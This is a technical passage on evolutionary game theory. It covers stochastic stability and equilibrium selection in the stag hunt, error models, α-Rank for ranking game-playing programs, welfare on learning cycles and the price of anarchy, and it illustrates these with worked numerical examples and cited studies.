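An alternative is to report a range of probabilities. In the stag hunt, every prior whose density stays between half and twice the uniform density gives hare a probability between 47% and 87%. This range includes 50%, so the payoffs alone don't determine even which outcome is more likely.

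Another method is to use a single representative starting point. Zhang and Hofbauer call an equilibrium centroid dominant if the trajectory from the centre of the strategy space, where every agent chooses each action with equal probability, leads to it. They prove that in two-action coordination games, an equilibrium that is both centroid dominant and risk-dominant has the largest basin. Hare-hare is an example. The centre is a reasonable choice for programs that begin by acting at random, but it gives hare-hare a probability of 1 and doesn't show how the result would change if they began differently.

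For a society that already has a convention, the relevant prior is the distribution of shocks that might disturb it. Schultz defines basin stability relative to such a distribution. Suppose two hunters are settled on hunting stag, and a shock resets one hunter's probability of doing so to a random value while the other's stays at 0.99. They return to hunting stag about 90% of the time, even though the stag basin covers only 26% of the square. The basin's size would therefore badly understate how secure the convention is against such shocks.

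Anyone who measures the agents' starting points should also check whether they are correlated, as they would be for copies of one program. Without such data, the prior over starting points can matter as much as the payoffs. In the very long run, the prior stops mattering only if agents never stop making errors, and each attractor's probability then depends on which errors are most likely.

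## What changes when agents keep making random errors?

The share of starting states in a basin predicts where agents end up only if they stay in the basin where they began. Agents who keep making random errors eventually leave every basin, so the long-run outcome depends on how often they leave each one.

Suppose ten hunters play the stag hunt in rounds. Each looks at the share of the group, including themselves, that hunted stag in the last round, and chooses the better action against a partner who hunts stag with that probability. Stag is better if the share is above 2/3, which means at least seven hunters. But each hunter independently makes a mistake with probability ε and hunts the other animal.

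Without errors, the group stays forever at all-hare or all-stag, whichever it reaches first. With errors, any number of hunters can hunt stag in any round, so all the states form one closed class and the process is ergodic. Its stationary distribution gives the long-run fraction of rounds that it spends in each state.

If fewer than seven hunted stag in the last round, everyone now aims for hare, and the group switches to stag only if at least seven err at once. If seven or more hunted stag, everyone aims for stag, and four errors are enough to switch the group to hare, because they leave only six stag hunters. When ε is small, the probability of leaving hare in a given round is about 120ε⁷, because there are 120 ways to choose seven hunters from ten. The probability of leaving stag is about 210ε⁴. The table uses the exact probabilities.

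| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait to leave hare | 110,000 rounds | 860 billion rounds |
| Average wait to leave stag | 78 rounds | 500,000 rounds |
| Share of rounds in which the group aims for stag | 0.07% | 0.00006% |

As the error rate ε goes to zero, the share for stag also goes to zero, even though each hunter gets 5 in all-stag and only 2 in all-hare. All-hare is therefore the only stochastically stable state, meaning the only one whose long-run probability stays above zero in this limit.

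The effect of the group's starting point fades at a steady rate. If one group starts at all-stag and another at all-hare, the gap between their probabilities of aiming for stag halves every 54 rounds when ε is 0.1, but only about every 350,000 rounds when ε is 0.01.

### Counting errors and building trees

*Evolutionary games on graphs* traces stochastic stability to a 1990 article by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. Two 1993 articles turned it into a way of choosing between equilibria. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread while mutations keep occurring. In Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, agents know only part of what others have done, usually choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. Young also proved a general theorem for finding the stable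 states of such processes.

The method first finds the closed classes of the process without errors, which in a coordination game are usually its conventions. It then finds the smallest number of errors that can move the population from each convention to every other. Comparing these numbers directly is enough when there are two conventions, but with more, the population may move between them by several routes, so the method compares trees of transitions between conventions.

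Suppose the hunters could also settle on deer, and that moving directly from one convention to another takes the following numbers of errors, which are invented for illustration.

| From | To hare | To deer | To stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare** | – | 3 | 7 |
| **Deer** | 4 | – | 3 |
| **Stag** | 6 | 5 | – |

A tree rooted at stag gives hare and deer one outgoing arrow each, so that following the arrows always leads to stag. The stag tree with the fewest errors goes from hare to deer and from deer to stag, for a total of 3 + 3 = 6 errors. The minimum is 8 for a tree rooted at deer and 9 for one rooted at hare. Stag has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable. Without deer, hare would be stable instead, because moving from hare to stag would take seven errors and moving from stag to hare only six.

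This works because of a theorem about Markov chains. A state's stationary probability is proportional to the sum, over all trees rooted at it, of the product of the transition probabilities along each tree's arrows. A transition that takes r errors has a probability of order εʳ, so a tree that takes six errors in total contributes a term of order ε⁶, which is far larger than one of order ε⁸ or ε⁹ when ε is small. In the original stag hunt, the same reasoning gives a ratio of stag to hare of about 120ε⁷/(210ε⁴), or 0.57ε³.

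In large populations playing symmetric two-action coordination games, this method selects the risk-dominant action. That action is the best reply over more than half the range of population shares, so it takes more errors to move the population away from it than to bring the population to it.

### Waits longer than any relevant horizon

If the ten hunters go out once a day and err 1% of the time, a group that starts at all-stag stays there for about 1,400 years on average. Adding hunters makes the group stay there much longer. With a hundred hunters, leaving all-stag takes 34 simultaneous errors, and even at an error rate of 10% the average wait is about 14 billion rounds.

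In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) concluded that history largely determines behaviour in large populations where any two agents are equally likely to meet. He also showed that a population can reach its long-run outcome much sooner if agents interact only with a few neighbours.

If the hunters stand in a circle, reconsider one at a time, and respond only to the two beside them, stag is the better choice only when both neighbours hunt it. When everyone hunts stag, a single hunter who switches to hare by mistake gives both neighbours a reason to follow. Two times in three, one of them reconsiders before the first hunter corrects the mistake. Each of the two hare hunters then has a neighbour hunting hare, so neither has a reason to switch back, and hare hunting can spread around the circle without further errors. Moving from all-hare to all-stag, by contrast,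 takes errors by at least half the group.

The same local accident can begin anywhere on the circle, so a larger circle doesn't delay it. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) explains the proof, which shows that even if nobody outside a small neighbourhood ever chooses the risk-dominant action, everyone inside will probably be using it after some fixed time. The average wait, measured in revisions per agent, therefore stays below a limit that does not depend on population size. This is bad for the hunters, because local interaction speeds up the change to the convention with the lower payoff.

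The shape of the network matters as well as the number of neighbours. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, find that the risk-dominant action spreads quickly on sparse networks that resemble a line or a grid, and slowly on highly connected ones with long-range links. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) cites simulations in which denser and more clustered networks promoted the efficient outcome under noisy best response. This may be partly because agents on such networks are slow to abandon an efficient convention once they reach it.

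Intermediate conventions also shorten the wait. In the example with deer, going straight from hare to stag takes seven errors, so at an error rate of 0.01 the wait is on the order of 10¹⁴ rounds. Stopping at deer splits the journey into two moves of three errors each, with waits on the order of a million rounds. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution* (Ellison, 2000) turned this observation into a test that often makes the trees unnecessary. The radius of a convention is the fewest errors needed to leave it, which for stag is five. The modified coradius is the number of errors on the hardest journey to the convention, minus the errors needed to leave each stop on the way. For stag, that is 6 − 3 = 3. A convention is stochastically stable if its radius is larger than its modified coradius. Stag is therefore stochastically stable, and the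 population reaches it after a wait of order ε⁻³.

Another reply to the objection is that real errors are not vanishingly rare. If the error rate in a large, well-mixed group is above one third, fewer than two thirds of the hunters hunt stag even if they all mean to, and the stag convention collapses without any unusual coincidence. In 2013, Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young proved a similar result for agents who make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. With enough noise, the risk-dominated equilibrium disappears.

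Combining local and random contacts can reduce the error rate needed for a better action to spread quickly. Ellison and colleagues consider agents on a circle who get 2 for coordinating on the better action, 1 for coordinating on the other, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. Each agent responds to two neighbours and two agents drawn at random. Without errors, small clusters that use the better action tend to shrink and disappear. But if the error rate ε is above 6.5%, the better action quickly spreads to a share of the population above 1 − 1.5ε, which is nearly 90% when ε is 7%.

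These results rebut the objection only for some networks and noise levels. It still applies to a large, well-mixed population with rare errors, where the prior over starting states remains the better guide to the outcome.

### Which errors are likely?

The counting method assumes that errors are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that this assumption is hard to defend if errors represent experiments. Hunters who already get the game's highest payoff have little reason to try something else, while those hunting hares may hope to find something better.

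Suppose the ten hunters err 10% of the time when they aim for hare and 1% of the time when they aim for stag. According to the table, they switch from hare to stag after 110,000 rounds on average, and from stag to hare after 500,000. They aim for stag in 82% of rounds, compared with 0.07% when the error rate is 10% for both.

Bergin and Lipman prove that this freedom removes all of the method's predictive power. For any long-run distribution that is possible without errors, such as a 30% chance of all-hare and a 70% chance of all-stag, there are error rates that make the stationary distribution approach it as they tend to zero. The theorem holds for almost any model of how errors affect behaviour, as long as error rates can vary freely between states.

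But the rates must fall at different speeds. If the error rate at stag is always a tenth of the rate at hare, all-hare is still the only stable state in the limit. With rates of 1% at hare and 0.1% at stag, the hunters aim for hare more than 99% of the time. If the rate at stag is instead the square of the rate at hare, four errors at stag are as unlikely as eight at hare, and all-stag becomes stable. Rates of 10% at hare and 1% at stag fit both descriptions. An analyst who has measured the rates should therefore calculate the stationary distribution at those rates, because the limit depends on how they would change if errors became rarer.

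Error rates may also change over time. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Lawrence Blume in which agents experiment less in a state the more often they have visited it. If experimentation declines fast enough, several long-run outcomes are possible again, so early history can have a permanent effect.

One response is to derive error rates from payoffs. Under the logit rule, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it sacrifices, so the analyst adds up losses instead of counting errors. If the ten hunters reconsider one at a time, the first to leave all-hare gives up 2, the next 1.7, and so on down to 0.2 for the seventh, a total of 7.7. The first to leave all-stag gives up 1, and the next three give up 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 2.2. All-hare remains stable, by an even wider margin than when errors are counted. Guo notes that on any network, logit errors select the profile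 with the highest potential, which in the stag hunt is also all-hare.

The logit rule and the argument about experimentation rest on different assumptions about what discourages mistakes. Under logit, only the loss relative to the better action matters, and this loss is just 1 for a lone hare hunter among stag hunters, who earns 4 instead of 5. If agents experiment because they are dissatisfied, the level of their payoff matters, which favours stag. Deriving errors from payoffs makes the assumption explicit, but we still need evidence about which kind of error agents make.

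Attitudes to risk can change the result as well. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the expected value of a random payoff R with

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where E denotes the expected value. Agents with a positive β seek risk, and those with a negative β avoid it. For example, an agent with β = 0.2 values an even chance of 5 or nothing at about 3.1 instead of 2.5. In the stag hunt, this is roughly the point at which stag and hare are equally attractive when half the population hunts each. With constant errors and a large population, a higher β makes all-stag stochastically stable and a lower one makes all-hare stable.

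Mohammadi and colleagues find the same tendency under logit errors. They also identify equilibria that are stable whatever the agents' attitude to risk. Such an equilibrium must give everyone at least as high a payoff as the alternative, and its action must have the better worst case. The stag hunt has no equilibrium of this kind, because the stag equilibrium has the higher payoff but hunting hare has the better worst case.

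### When agents copy success

Agents who copy others can reach the opposite result from agents who best-respond. Guo cites a 1996 proof by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo that imitating the best, with random matching in each period, selects the efficient equilibrium.

Suppose the ten hunters form random pairs each round, and everyone then copies the hunter who earned the most, again with errors. Two errors are enough to move the group from all-hare to all-stag if the two hunters who make them are paired. They earn 5, everyone else earns 2, and the whole group copies them. Leaving all-stag takes at least five errors, because a single pair of stag hunters still earns more than anyone else. At an error rate of 1%, the group leaves hare after about 2,000 rounds and stag after about 320 million. Copying the top earner thus makes the better convention stable and shortens the wait to reach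 it.

Many learning programs neither calculate a best response nor see what others earn. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017) studies agents that reinforce their own successful actions. It proves that these agents' stochastically stable pure states are Nash equilibria in games where one agent's best response never harms another. The stag hunt is not in this class, because a hunter who switches from stag to hare lowers a hare-hunting partner's payoff from 4 to 2. For games in the class, the theorem does not identify which equilibrium is stable.

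### The price of stochastic anarchy

The price of anarchy compares the best possible outcome with the worst Nash equilibrium. In *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy* (2008), Christine Chung, Katrina Ligett, Kirk Pruhs and Aaron Roth proposed a variant limited to stochastically stable states, so that an equilibrium that a few mistakes would destroy no longer determines the result.

They applied it to jobs that choose between machines. Suppose each of two jobs takes one minute on its own fast machine and 100 minutes on the other job's. If both start on their slow machines, neither gains by moving alone, because it would share a machine with the other job and finish after 101 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium 100 times worse than the best arrangement, and the ratio grows without limit as the slow machines get slower.

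Chung and colleagues assume that agents usually imitate actions that did well in a sample of recent rounds. They prove that with two jobs and two machines, the jobs take at most twice as long in the worst stochastically stable state as in the best arrangement. For any fixed number of jobs and machines, the ratio between the two times stays bounded however much the running times differ.

This reassurance depends on the learning rule. In the stag hunt with ten best-responding hunters, the stable state is also the worst equilibrium, so the price of stochastic anarchy is 50/20, or 2.5, the same as the ordinary price of anarchy. If the hunters copy the highest earner instead, the price of stochastic anarchy falls to 1. The measure also leaves out how long it takes to reach the stable state, so a group may spend its whole existence in an equilibrium that the measure doesn't count.

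### Ranking game-playing agents

Researchers have used the same idea to rank computer programs that play games. Ranking is difficult when program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because no single scale of strength can represent these results. *α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution* (Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) proposed a solution and tried it on data from AlphaGo, AlphaZero, simulated football and poker.

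α-Rank imagines a population of m agents for each role in the game. At first, everyone in a population uses the same program. Occasionally one agent switches to another program, which either takes over its population or dies out before the next switch. If the new program earns Δ more than the old one, it takes over with probability

(1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−αmΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The parameter α sets how strongly selection favours higher payoffs. Worse programs sometimes take over, so the process has a unique stationary distribution, and α-Rank scores programs by how much of that distribution they occupy. Three programs that beat each other in a symmetrical cycle get equal scores.

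In the two-player stag hunt, the stationary probability of each pure profile is proportional to exp(α(m − 1)Φ), where Φ is its potential. With α = 0.1 and m = 51 agents in each population, hare-hare has a probability of 99.3% and stag-stag 0.7%. A high score therefore means that a program is hard to displace, but it doesn't measure how well the program's users do.

This ranking also depends on how errors are modeled. OpenSpiel, a software library from DeepMind, includes a version of α-Rank that gives every harmful switch the same small probability. In the stag hunt, this version scores hare-hare and stag-stag equally, because a single error is enough to leave either profile, and the next improving switch is equally likely to lead to either one.

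α-Rank is hard to compute for large games because it needs a payoff for every combination of programs. Ten roles with ten programs each give ten billion combinations. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that building the method's Markov chain becomes infeasible beyond a small number of agents, and proposed an approximation that uses stochastic optimisation. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland and colleagues (2019) worked out how many matches are needed for a reliable ranking when results are noisy. In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller and colleagues (2020) used α-Rank during training to choose the mixture of opponents against which new programs learn.

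Hakim and colleagues describe Young's work on conventions as an important precursor of their own, but their calculation still depends on the starting point. For two hunters who start at a random pure profile, it gives a 7/12 chance of settling initially on hare-hare. The 99.3% in the α-Rank example is instead the share of time the populations spend at hare-hare after they have had time to leave each convention many times.

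## How should welfare be measured on a cycle?

At a fixed point, total welfare is a single number, such as the 10 that two stag hunters earn between them. On a cycle it can change from one moment to the next, so the usual approach is to average it over time. If W(t) is the total payoff at time t, time-averaged welfare is the limit of

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ W(t) dt

as T grows, provided that this limit exists. On a limit cycle it exists and equals the average over one lap. On a heteroclinic cycle, with its ever longer stops, the running average may never settle.

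One has to calculate welfare at each moment and then average it, because welfare calculated from the average behaviour can be quite different. Two friends who both go to the park on odd days and to the cinema on even days meet every day. If each chose independently at random with the same frequencies, they would meet only half the time.

Under the replicator equation, a cycle in a two-player game yields the same average payoffs as a Nash equilibrium if no action's probability comes close to zero. The logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's payoff minus the agent's average payoff. If the probability stays away from zero, its logarithm stays bounded, so this difference averages out to zero over a long period and every action earns the same as the agent does. Each agent's average strategy therefore leaves the other indifferent between all its actions, so the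 two average strategies form a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs as the cycle. The circling learners in matching pennies are an example. A cycle can do better or worse than such an equilibrium only if it comes ever closer to the edges of the strategy space, where some actions almost disappear.

### A cycle that beats the only equilibrium

In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied a game with a cycle of this kind, Asymmetric Cyclic Matching Pennies. As in Jordan's game, three agents form a ring and each wants to differ from the one before it, but the stakes are unequal. The table gives an agent's payoff, where M is at least 1.

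| | Agent before plays heads | Agent before plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0 | 1 |
| **Tails** | M | 0 |

If all three agents make the same choice, nobody earns anything. In each of the other six pure profiles, one agent gets M, one gets 1 and one gets 0, so the total is M + 1. Expected welfare is therefore (M + 1) times the probability that the three choices are not all the same.

In the only Nash equilibrium, every agent plays heads with probability 1/(M + 1), which makes the next agent indifferent between heads and tails. Each agent's expected payoff is M/(M + 1), for a total of 3M/(M + 1). With M = 7, each agent plays heads one time in eight, all three choose the same side 67% of the time, and the expected total payoff is 2.625. The six profiles with a total payoff of 8 form the same loop as in Jordan's game, and the agent with a payoff of 0 is always the next to switch.

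Let xᵢ be agent i's probability of playing heads. The replicator equation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)(1 − (M + 1)xᵢ₋₁),

where the agent before agent 1 is agent 3. Close to the equilibrium, let dᵢ be the amount by which xᵢ exceeds its equilibrium value. Then dᵢ changes at a rate of about −M/(M + 1) times dᵢ₋₁. If all three deviations are equal, they shrink together. Otherwise, agent 1's deviation pushes agent 2 the opposite way, agent 2 pushes agent 3, and the correction reaches agent 1 late and overshoots. With M = 7, differences between the agents grow at a rate of about 0.44 as they rotate around the ring.

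Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that learners go on to reach the loop has several stages, because welfare does not rise all the way. For M above 5, they show that welfare rises whenever it is at or below the equilibrium level, except at the equilibrium itself. Once it is above that level, they follow the product of xᵢᴹ(1 − xᵢ) over the three agents, which shrinks at a proportional rate of

(M + 1)(W − 3M/(M + 1)).

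This product tends to zero, so the agents approach the boundary, where at least one of them plays a pure strategy. A longer argument shows that they then follow the six-profile loop. When M is at least 7, this happens from every starting point where all strategies are in use, except those where all three agents have the same probability of heads. Welfare tends to M + 1, the highest total in the game, and its advantage over equilibrium welfare grows without limit as M rises.

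A mediator could also achieve a total of M + 1 by picking one agent at random to play heads and telling the other two to play tails. Nobody would gain by disobeying. The learners reach the same total without a mediator, but divide it differently.

### The total settles but the shares do not

The table shows one lap of the loop for M = 7, after the learners have been on it for a long time. It gives the length of each stay as a multiple of the first. The last column is agent 1's average payoff from the beginning of play to the end of that stay.

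| Choices of agents 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs | Length of stay | Agent 1's average to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails, tails | 1, 7, 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0, 7, 1 | 0.15 | 0.875 |
| Tails, tails, heads | 7, 0, 1 | 8.0 | 6.14 |
| Tails, heads, heads | 7, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 6.24 |
| Tails, heads, tails | 0, 1, 7 | 64 | 0.875 |
| Heads, heads, tails | 1, 0, 7 | 9.4 | 0.89 |

The lengths of the stays follow from the replicator equation. An agent's log-odds of playing heads rise by 1 per unit of time while the agent before it plays tails, and fall by 7 while that agent plays heads. A stay with one agent on heads therefore lasts seven times as long as the previous two stays together, and a stay with two on heads lasts a seventh as long as the previous two together. The next lap takes about 515 times as long as this one.

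Total welfare is 8 throughout, so its time average exists. But agent 1's own average never converges. It keeps swinging between 0.875 and 6.24, and at its peak agent 1 has received 78% of everything the three agents have earned. The other two agents' averages swing the same way at different times, although few observers would wait long enough to see this.

The low point of 0.875 equals the equilibrium payoff. An agent switches when both actions would have earned it the same so far, which happens when the agent before it has played heads an eighth of the time. Either action would then have averaged 7/8. A long-run average of total welfare therefore does not show the periods in which two of the three agents have gained almost nothing from leaving the equilibrium.

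Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, found that the agents' average strategies can also fail to settle. In three games, including Jordan's and Shapley's, they proved that the time averages of replicator trajectories approach a closed path, which they called the Shapley polygon, instead of a point. The best-response dynamics in those games end up on the same path. Hofbauer et al., in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*, give a rigorous form of the principle behind this result, which is that in many games the time averages of replicator trajectories behave in the long run like best-response trajectories.

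### Learners who forget

These averages keep moving because the agents weight all past rounds equally, so their beliefs take longer to change as the record grows. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, studied fictitious play in which agents give recent rounds more weight. Their beliefs still cycle, but at a constant speed, so average play converges. As forgetting becomes slow and choices become nearly free of noise, the limit of average play approaches the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. In the ring game, laps of equal length would give each agent an average of 8/3, since all three would spend the same time in each role.

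Their theorem applies to a single large population playing a generalised rock-paper-scissors game with one cycle of best replies. In one example, the payoff is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, and −2 or −3 for a loss, depending on the actions. The three actions have probabilities of about 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41 in equilibrium, and about 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37 in the TASP. Someone who saw only average play could easily conclude that the population had reached equilibrium.

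The payoffs differ more clearly. At the equilibrium, everyone loses 0.53 a round on average. On the cycle, everyone has seen the same history and makes the same choice, so all matches are ties and nobody loses anything.

This class of games guarantees such a gain. With ties worth zero, an equilibrium that uses every action is unstable under best-response dynamics exactly when its payoff is negative. The cycle persists only when it yields a higher payoff than the equilibrium, and learning converges to the equilibrium when the cycle would yield less. This class is therefore a poor guide to whether cycling is beneficial in general.

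Simulations of Q-learning, which adds exploration, give similar examples. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) measured time-averaged welfare in Shapley's game and a mismatching version of matching pennies. In both games, agents earned more when they explored too little for learning to settle, so raising exploration to stop the cycling would have made them worse off.

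### Cycles in the laboratory

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) tested the prediction on 144 people, who played in groups of 12 against random opponents for up to 80 rounds. They added a fourth action, Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb earns 90 against each of the other three actions and nothing against itself, and each of the others earns 20 against Dumb. Dumb is not the best reply to any single action, but players in equilibrium would choose it half the time.

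In the unstable version, a win earns 120, a tie 90 and a loss nothing. In the stable version, a win earns 150 and a tie 60. Both have the same equilibrium, with an average payoff of 45. In the unstable version, the TASP gives Dumb no weight, and the payoff on the cycle is 90. The experimenters also varied the exchange rate between points and dollars, because higher stakes should make choices less noisy and move play in the unstable game further from equilibrium.

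| Treatment | Share of Dumb | Average payoff (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, high stakes | 26% | 59.4 |
| Unstable, low stakes | 37% | 54.5 |
| Stable, high stakes | 38% | 54.0 |
| Stable, low stakes | 42% | 49.1 |

In a regression, earnings were about 10% lower in the stable game than in the unstable game. The differences are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the theory implies. Players also chose Dumb more often over time in every treatment, although Cason and colleagues estimate that its share would level off at 22% in the unstable game with high stakes.

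The subjects apparently gained by avoiding Dumb, with no sign of a further gain from changing actions together. If they had chosen independently, playing each action as often as it was observed in the unstable game with high stakes, they would have earned about 59.4, the same as the fitted average. Mixing the other three actions equally and never playing Dumb would have earned them 70. The theoretical cycle earns 20 points more than that because everyone changes actions together.

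The 2009 paper reports no evidence of cycles. *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments* (2013) looks for them in the same data by measuring average angular momentum, which can detect weak rotation in noisy movement. It reports results consistent with the theory.

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) reports clearer cycles in groups of eight people who could adjust their strategies continuously. Each person played against the group's average strategy. When strategies could change only gradually, this average moved in distinct cycles, which changed direction when the experimenters reversed the order in which actions beat one another. Smaller cycles persisted even in a game where theory predicts that they die out. Where the TASP and the equilibrium differed, the TASP predicted average play better.

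In those unstable games, the predicted payoff is 48 at the equilibrium and about 51.1 on the cycle, a much smaller advantage than in the earlier experiment. A tie earns 60, but a population whose strategies change gradually is always spread over several actions, so its members do not always tie. If only their beliefs changed gradually and everyone always played the current best reply, they would all earn 60 on the same cycle. Welfare therefore depends on whether beliefs or strategies follow the path, as well as on the path itself.

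Average play can also be close to equilibrium even when behaviour is not. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* describes an experiment with fixed pairs of players in which average play was close to equilibrium in every treatment despite strong cycles. Average play near equilibrium does not show that players received their equilibrium payoffs.

### When moving is worse than standing still

Cycles can also be far worse than any equilibrium. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced sink equilibria to study agents who switch one at a time to their best replies. Their price of sinking is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst sink equilibrium. Kleinberg and colleagues report that this ratio can be very large even in games whose price of anarchy is 1, meaning that every Nash equilibrium achieves the best possible welfare. The two ratios are comparable in some classes of games,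 including certain congestion games.

A small example shows how they can diverge. In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 2, a loss 1 and a tie nothing. Suppose both agents also have a fourth action, quitting. If both quit, each gets 10. If only one quits, that agent gets 1.2 and the other gets nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to quit. Mixing rock, paper and scissors equally, which was the equilibrium of the original game, is no longer one because it earns only 1, and an agent could earn 1.2 by quitting.

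Agents who start on the six-profile loop never reach the outcome where both quit. The loser could earn 1.2 by quitting but 2 by switching to the winning action, so its best reply keeps the pair on the loop. Their total payoff there is 3, against 20 if both quit, so the price of sinking is 20/3, or about 6.7, and it grows without limit as the reward for quitting together rises. Agents that use fictitious play with long memories also get stuck on the loop. Once they have followed it for a long time, each agent's average payoff never falls below about 1.28, so quitting never looks like the best action.

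Large learning steps can lead to poor results even when the equilibrium is the best outcome. Chotibut and colleagues examined this problem in routing games. Czechowski and Piliouras cite work connecting chaotic learning with highly inefficient outcomes.

The crowding game from earlier shows how the loss arises. Suppose a share x of drivers takes the first of two roads. The travel time is 0.6x on that road and 0.4(1 − x) on the other. The two are equal at x = 0.4, where everyone's journey takes 0.24. For any other x, the average journey takes

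0.24 + (x − 0.4)².

Every departure from equilibrium therefore adds to the average time. Over a long period, the increase equals the mean squared distance from 0.4, whether the motion is periodic or chaotic.

With the learning parameter a set to 20 and a starting share of 0.30, as in the earlier example, the population eventually cycles through four shares: about 0.58, 0.03, 0.98 and 0.0005. These average 0.4, the equilibrium share, but the average journey takes 0.41, 69% longer than in equilibrium. If the steps were small enough for learning to settle, the drivers would avoid this loss.

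### What decides whether a cycle is good

Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for conditions that rule out such losses. The Poincaré-Bendixson theorem implies that smooth motion in a plane cannot be chaotic. They extended its conclusion to games with any number of agents, as long as each agent has two actions and its payoff depends on at most one other agent. Under a broad class of follow-the-regularised-leader rules, trajectories that stay away from pure strategies can approach only a fixed point, a periodic cycle or a loop of paths between fixed points.

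The absence of chaos does not guarantee good outcomes. For their welfare result, Czechowski and Piliouras consider agents in a ring and add a condition on payoffs: which of its neighbour's actions is worse for an agent must depend on the agent's own action. Time-averaged total welfare is then at least as high as in the worst Nash equilibrium, whether or not learning converges.

The proof uses the fact that these learners have no regret in the long run, meaning that no fixed action would have given them a higher average payoff. Each agent therefore averages at least its max-min payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever its neighbour does. If no agent has a dominant action, the condition ensures a mixed equilibrium at which every agent gets exactly its max-min payoff, so the agents' total average payoff is at least their total at that equilibrium. If some agent has a dominant action,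 learning converges to the game's only equilibrium.

The guarantee is a lower limit, and learners may do much better. In a ring of five agents with the payoffs of Asymmetric Cyclic Matching Pennies and M = 3, the total payoff is 3.75 at the equilibrium and 8 on the cycle that learners approach. In another example, two of four agents try to match the agent before them and two try to differ from it. The total is 0 at the mixed equilibrium, but in simulations almost every starting point leads to one of two pure equilibria with a total of 4.

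A higher total payoff for the learners may come at the expense of people outside the game. In *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, Ligett and Piliouras describe work on firms that compete on price, which make no profit in the standard equilibria but can make substantial profits when they learn without regret. This counts as an improvement only if the welfare measure leaves out the customers, who pay higher prices.

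The condition on payoffs matters because it excludes actions that harm a neighbour whatever the neighbour does. Suppose that in the three-agent ring with M = 7, each agent that plays heads also lowers the next agent's payoff by 10. The next agent cannot avoid this loss, so its incentives do not change, and neither do the replicator equation, the equilibrium or the loop. But heads is rare at the equilibrium and common on the loop, so welfare falls more on the loop. The equilibrium total falls from 2.625 to −1.125, while the total on the loop falls from 8 to −2 when one agent plays heads and to −12 when two do. The loop total was much higher than the equilibrium total, and is now lower at every stop. Whether cycling is good or bad therefore depends on how the agents affect one another's payoffs, and we cannot determine it even from a complete description of how they learn and move.

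## How can welfare be compared across attractors?

A game with several attractors can end at several levels of welfare, each with its own probability. A designer choosing between two learning rules therefore has to compare two probability distributions over welfare. Computer scientists usually do this by taking the ratio of welfare to its best possible value.

### Worst, best and average equilibrium

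The price of anarchy is the best possible total welfare divided by the total welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best Nash equilibrium instead. The average price of anarchy, which Panageas and Piliouras introduced, uses the average total welfare across equilibria, weighted by the size of their basins of attraction. For games with costs instead of payoffs, one inverts the fraction, so 1 is always the ideal value.

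In the stag hunt the price of anarchy is 2.5, and the price of stability is 1 because stag-stag is an equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras give the following values for other games.

| Game | Average price of anarchy | Price of stability | Price of anarchy, pure equilibria | Price of anarchy, all equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n agents, n identical machines | 1 | 1 | 1 | Grows like log n / log log n |
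| Symmetric load balancing | 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Grows at least that fast |
| w-coordination game | 1.15 to 1.21 for the worst w | 1 | Grows with w | Grows with w |
| The same game on a star network | 1.15 to 1.42 for the worst case | 1 | Grows with w | Grows with w |

In the first two games, agents choose among machines, and outcomes are compared by the delay on the slowest machine. When n agents share n identical machines, everyone choosing at random is a Nash equilibrium, and some machines then get several agents. But replicator dynamics lead from almost every starting point to one agent per machine, which is the best arrangement.

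The proof relies on a property called weak stability. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one randomising agent commits to a single strategy it was using, every other randomising agent remains indifferent among the strategies it was mixing. In linear congestion games and network coordination games, only weakly stable equilibria can have a basin of positive volume. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is not weakly stable, because a hunter whose partner commits to stag strictly prefers stag.

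In the w-coordination game, two agents get 1 each if both choose the first action, w each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Each agent's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is w/(w + 1), so the price of anarchy is w + 1, or 101 when w = 100. But in that case the better equilibrium attracts at least 100/101 of all starting points, so the average price of anarchy is at most 1.01.

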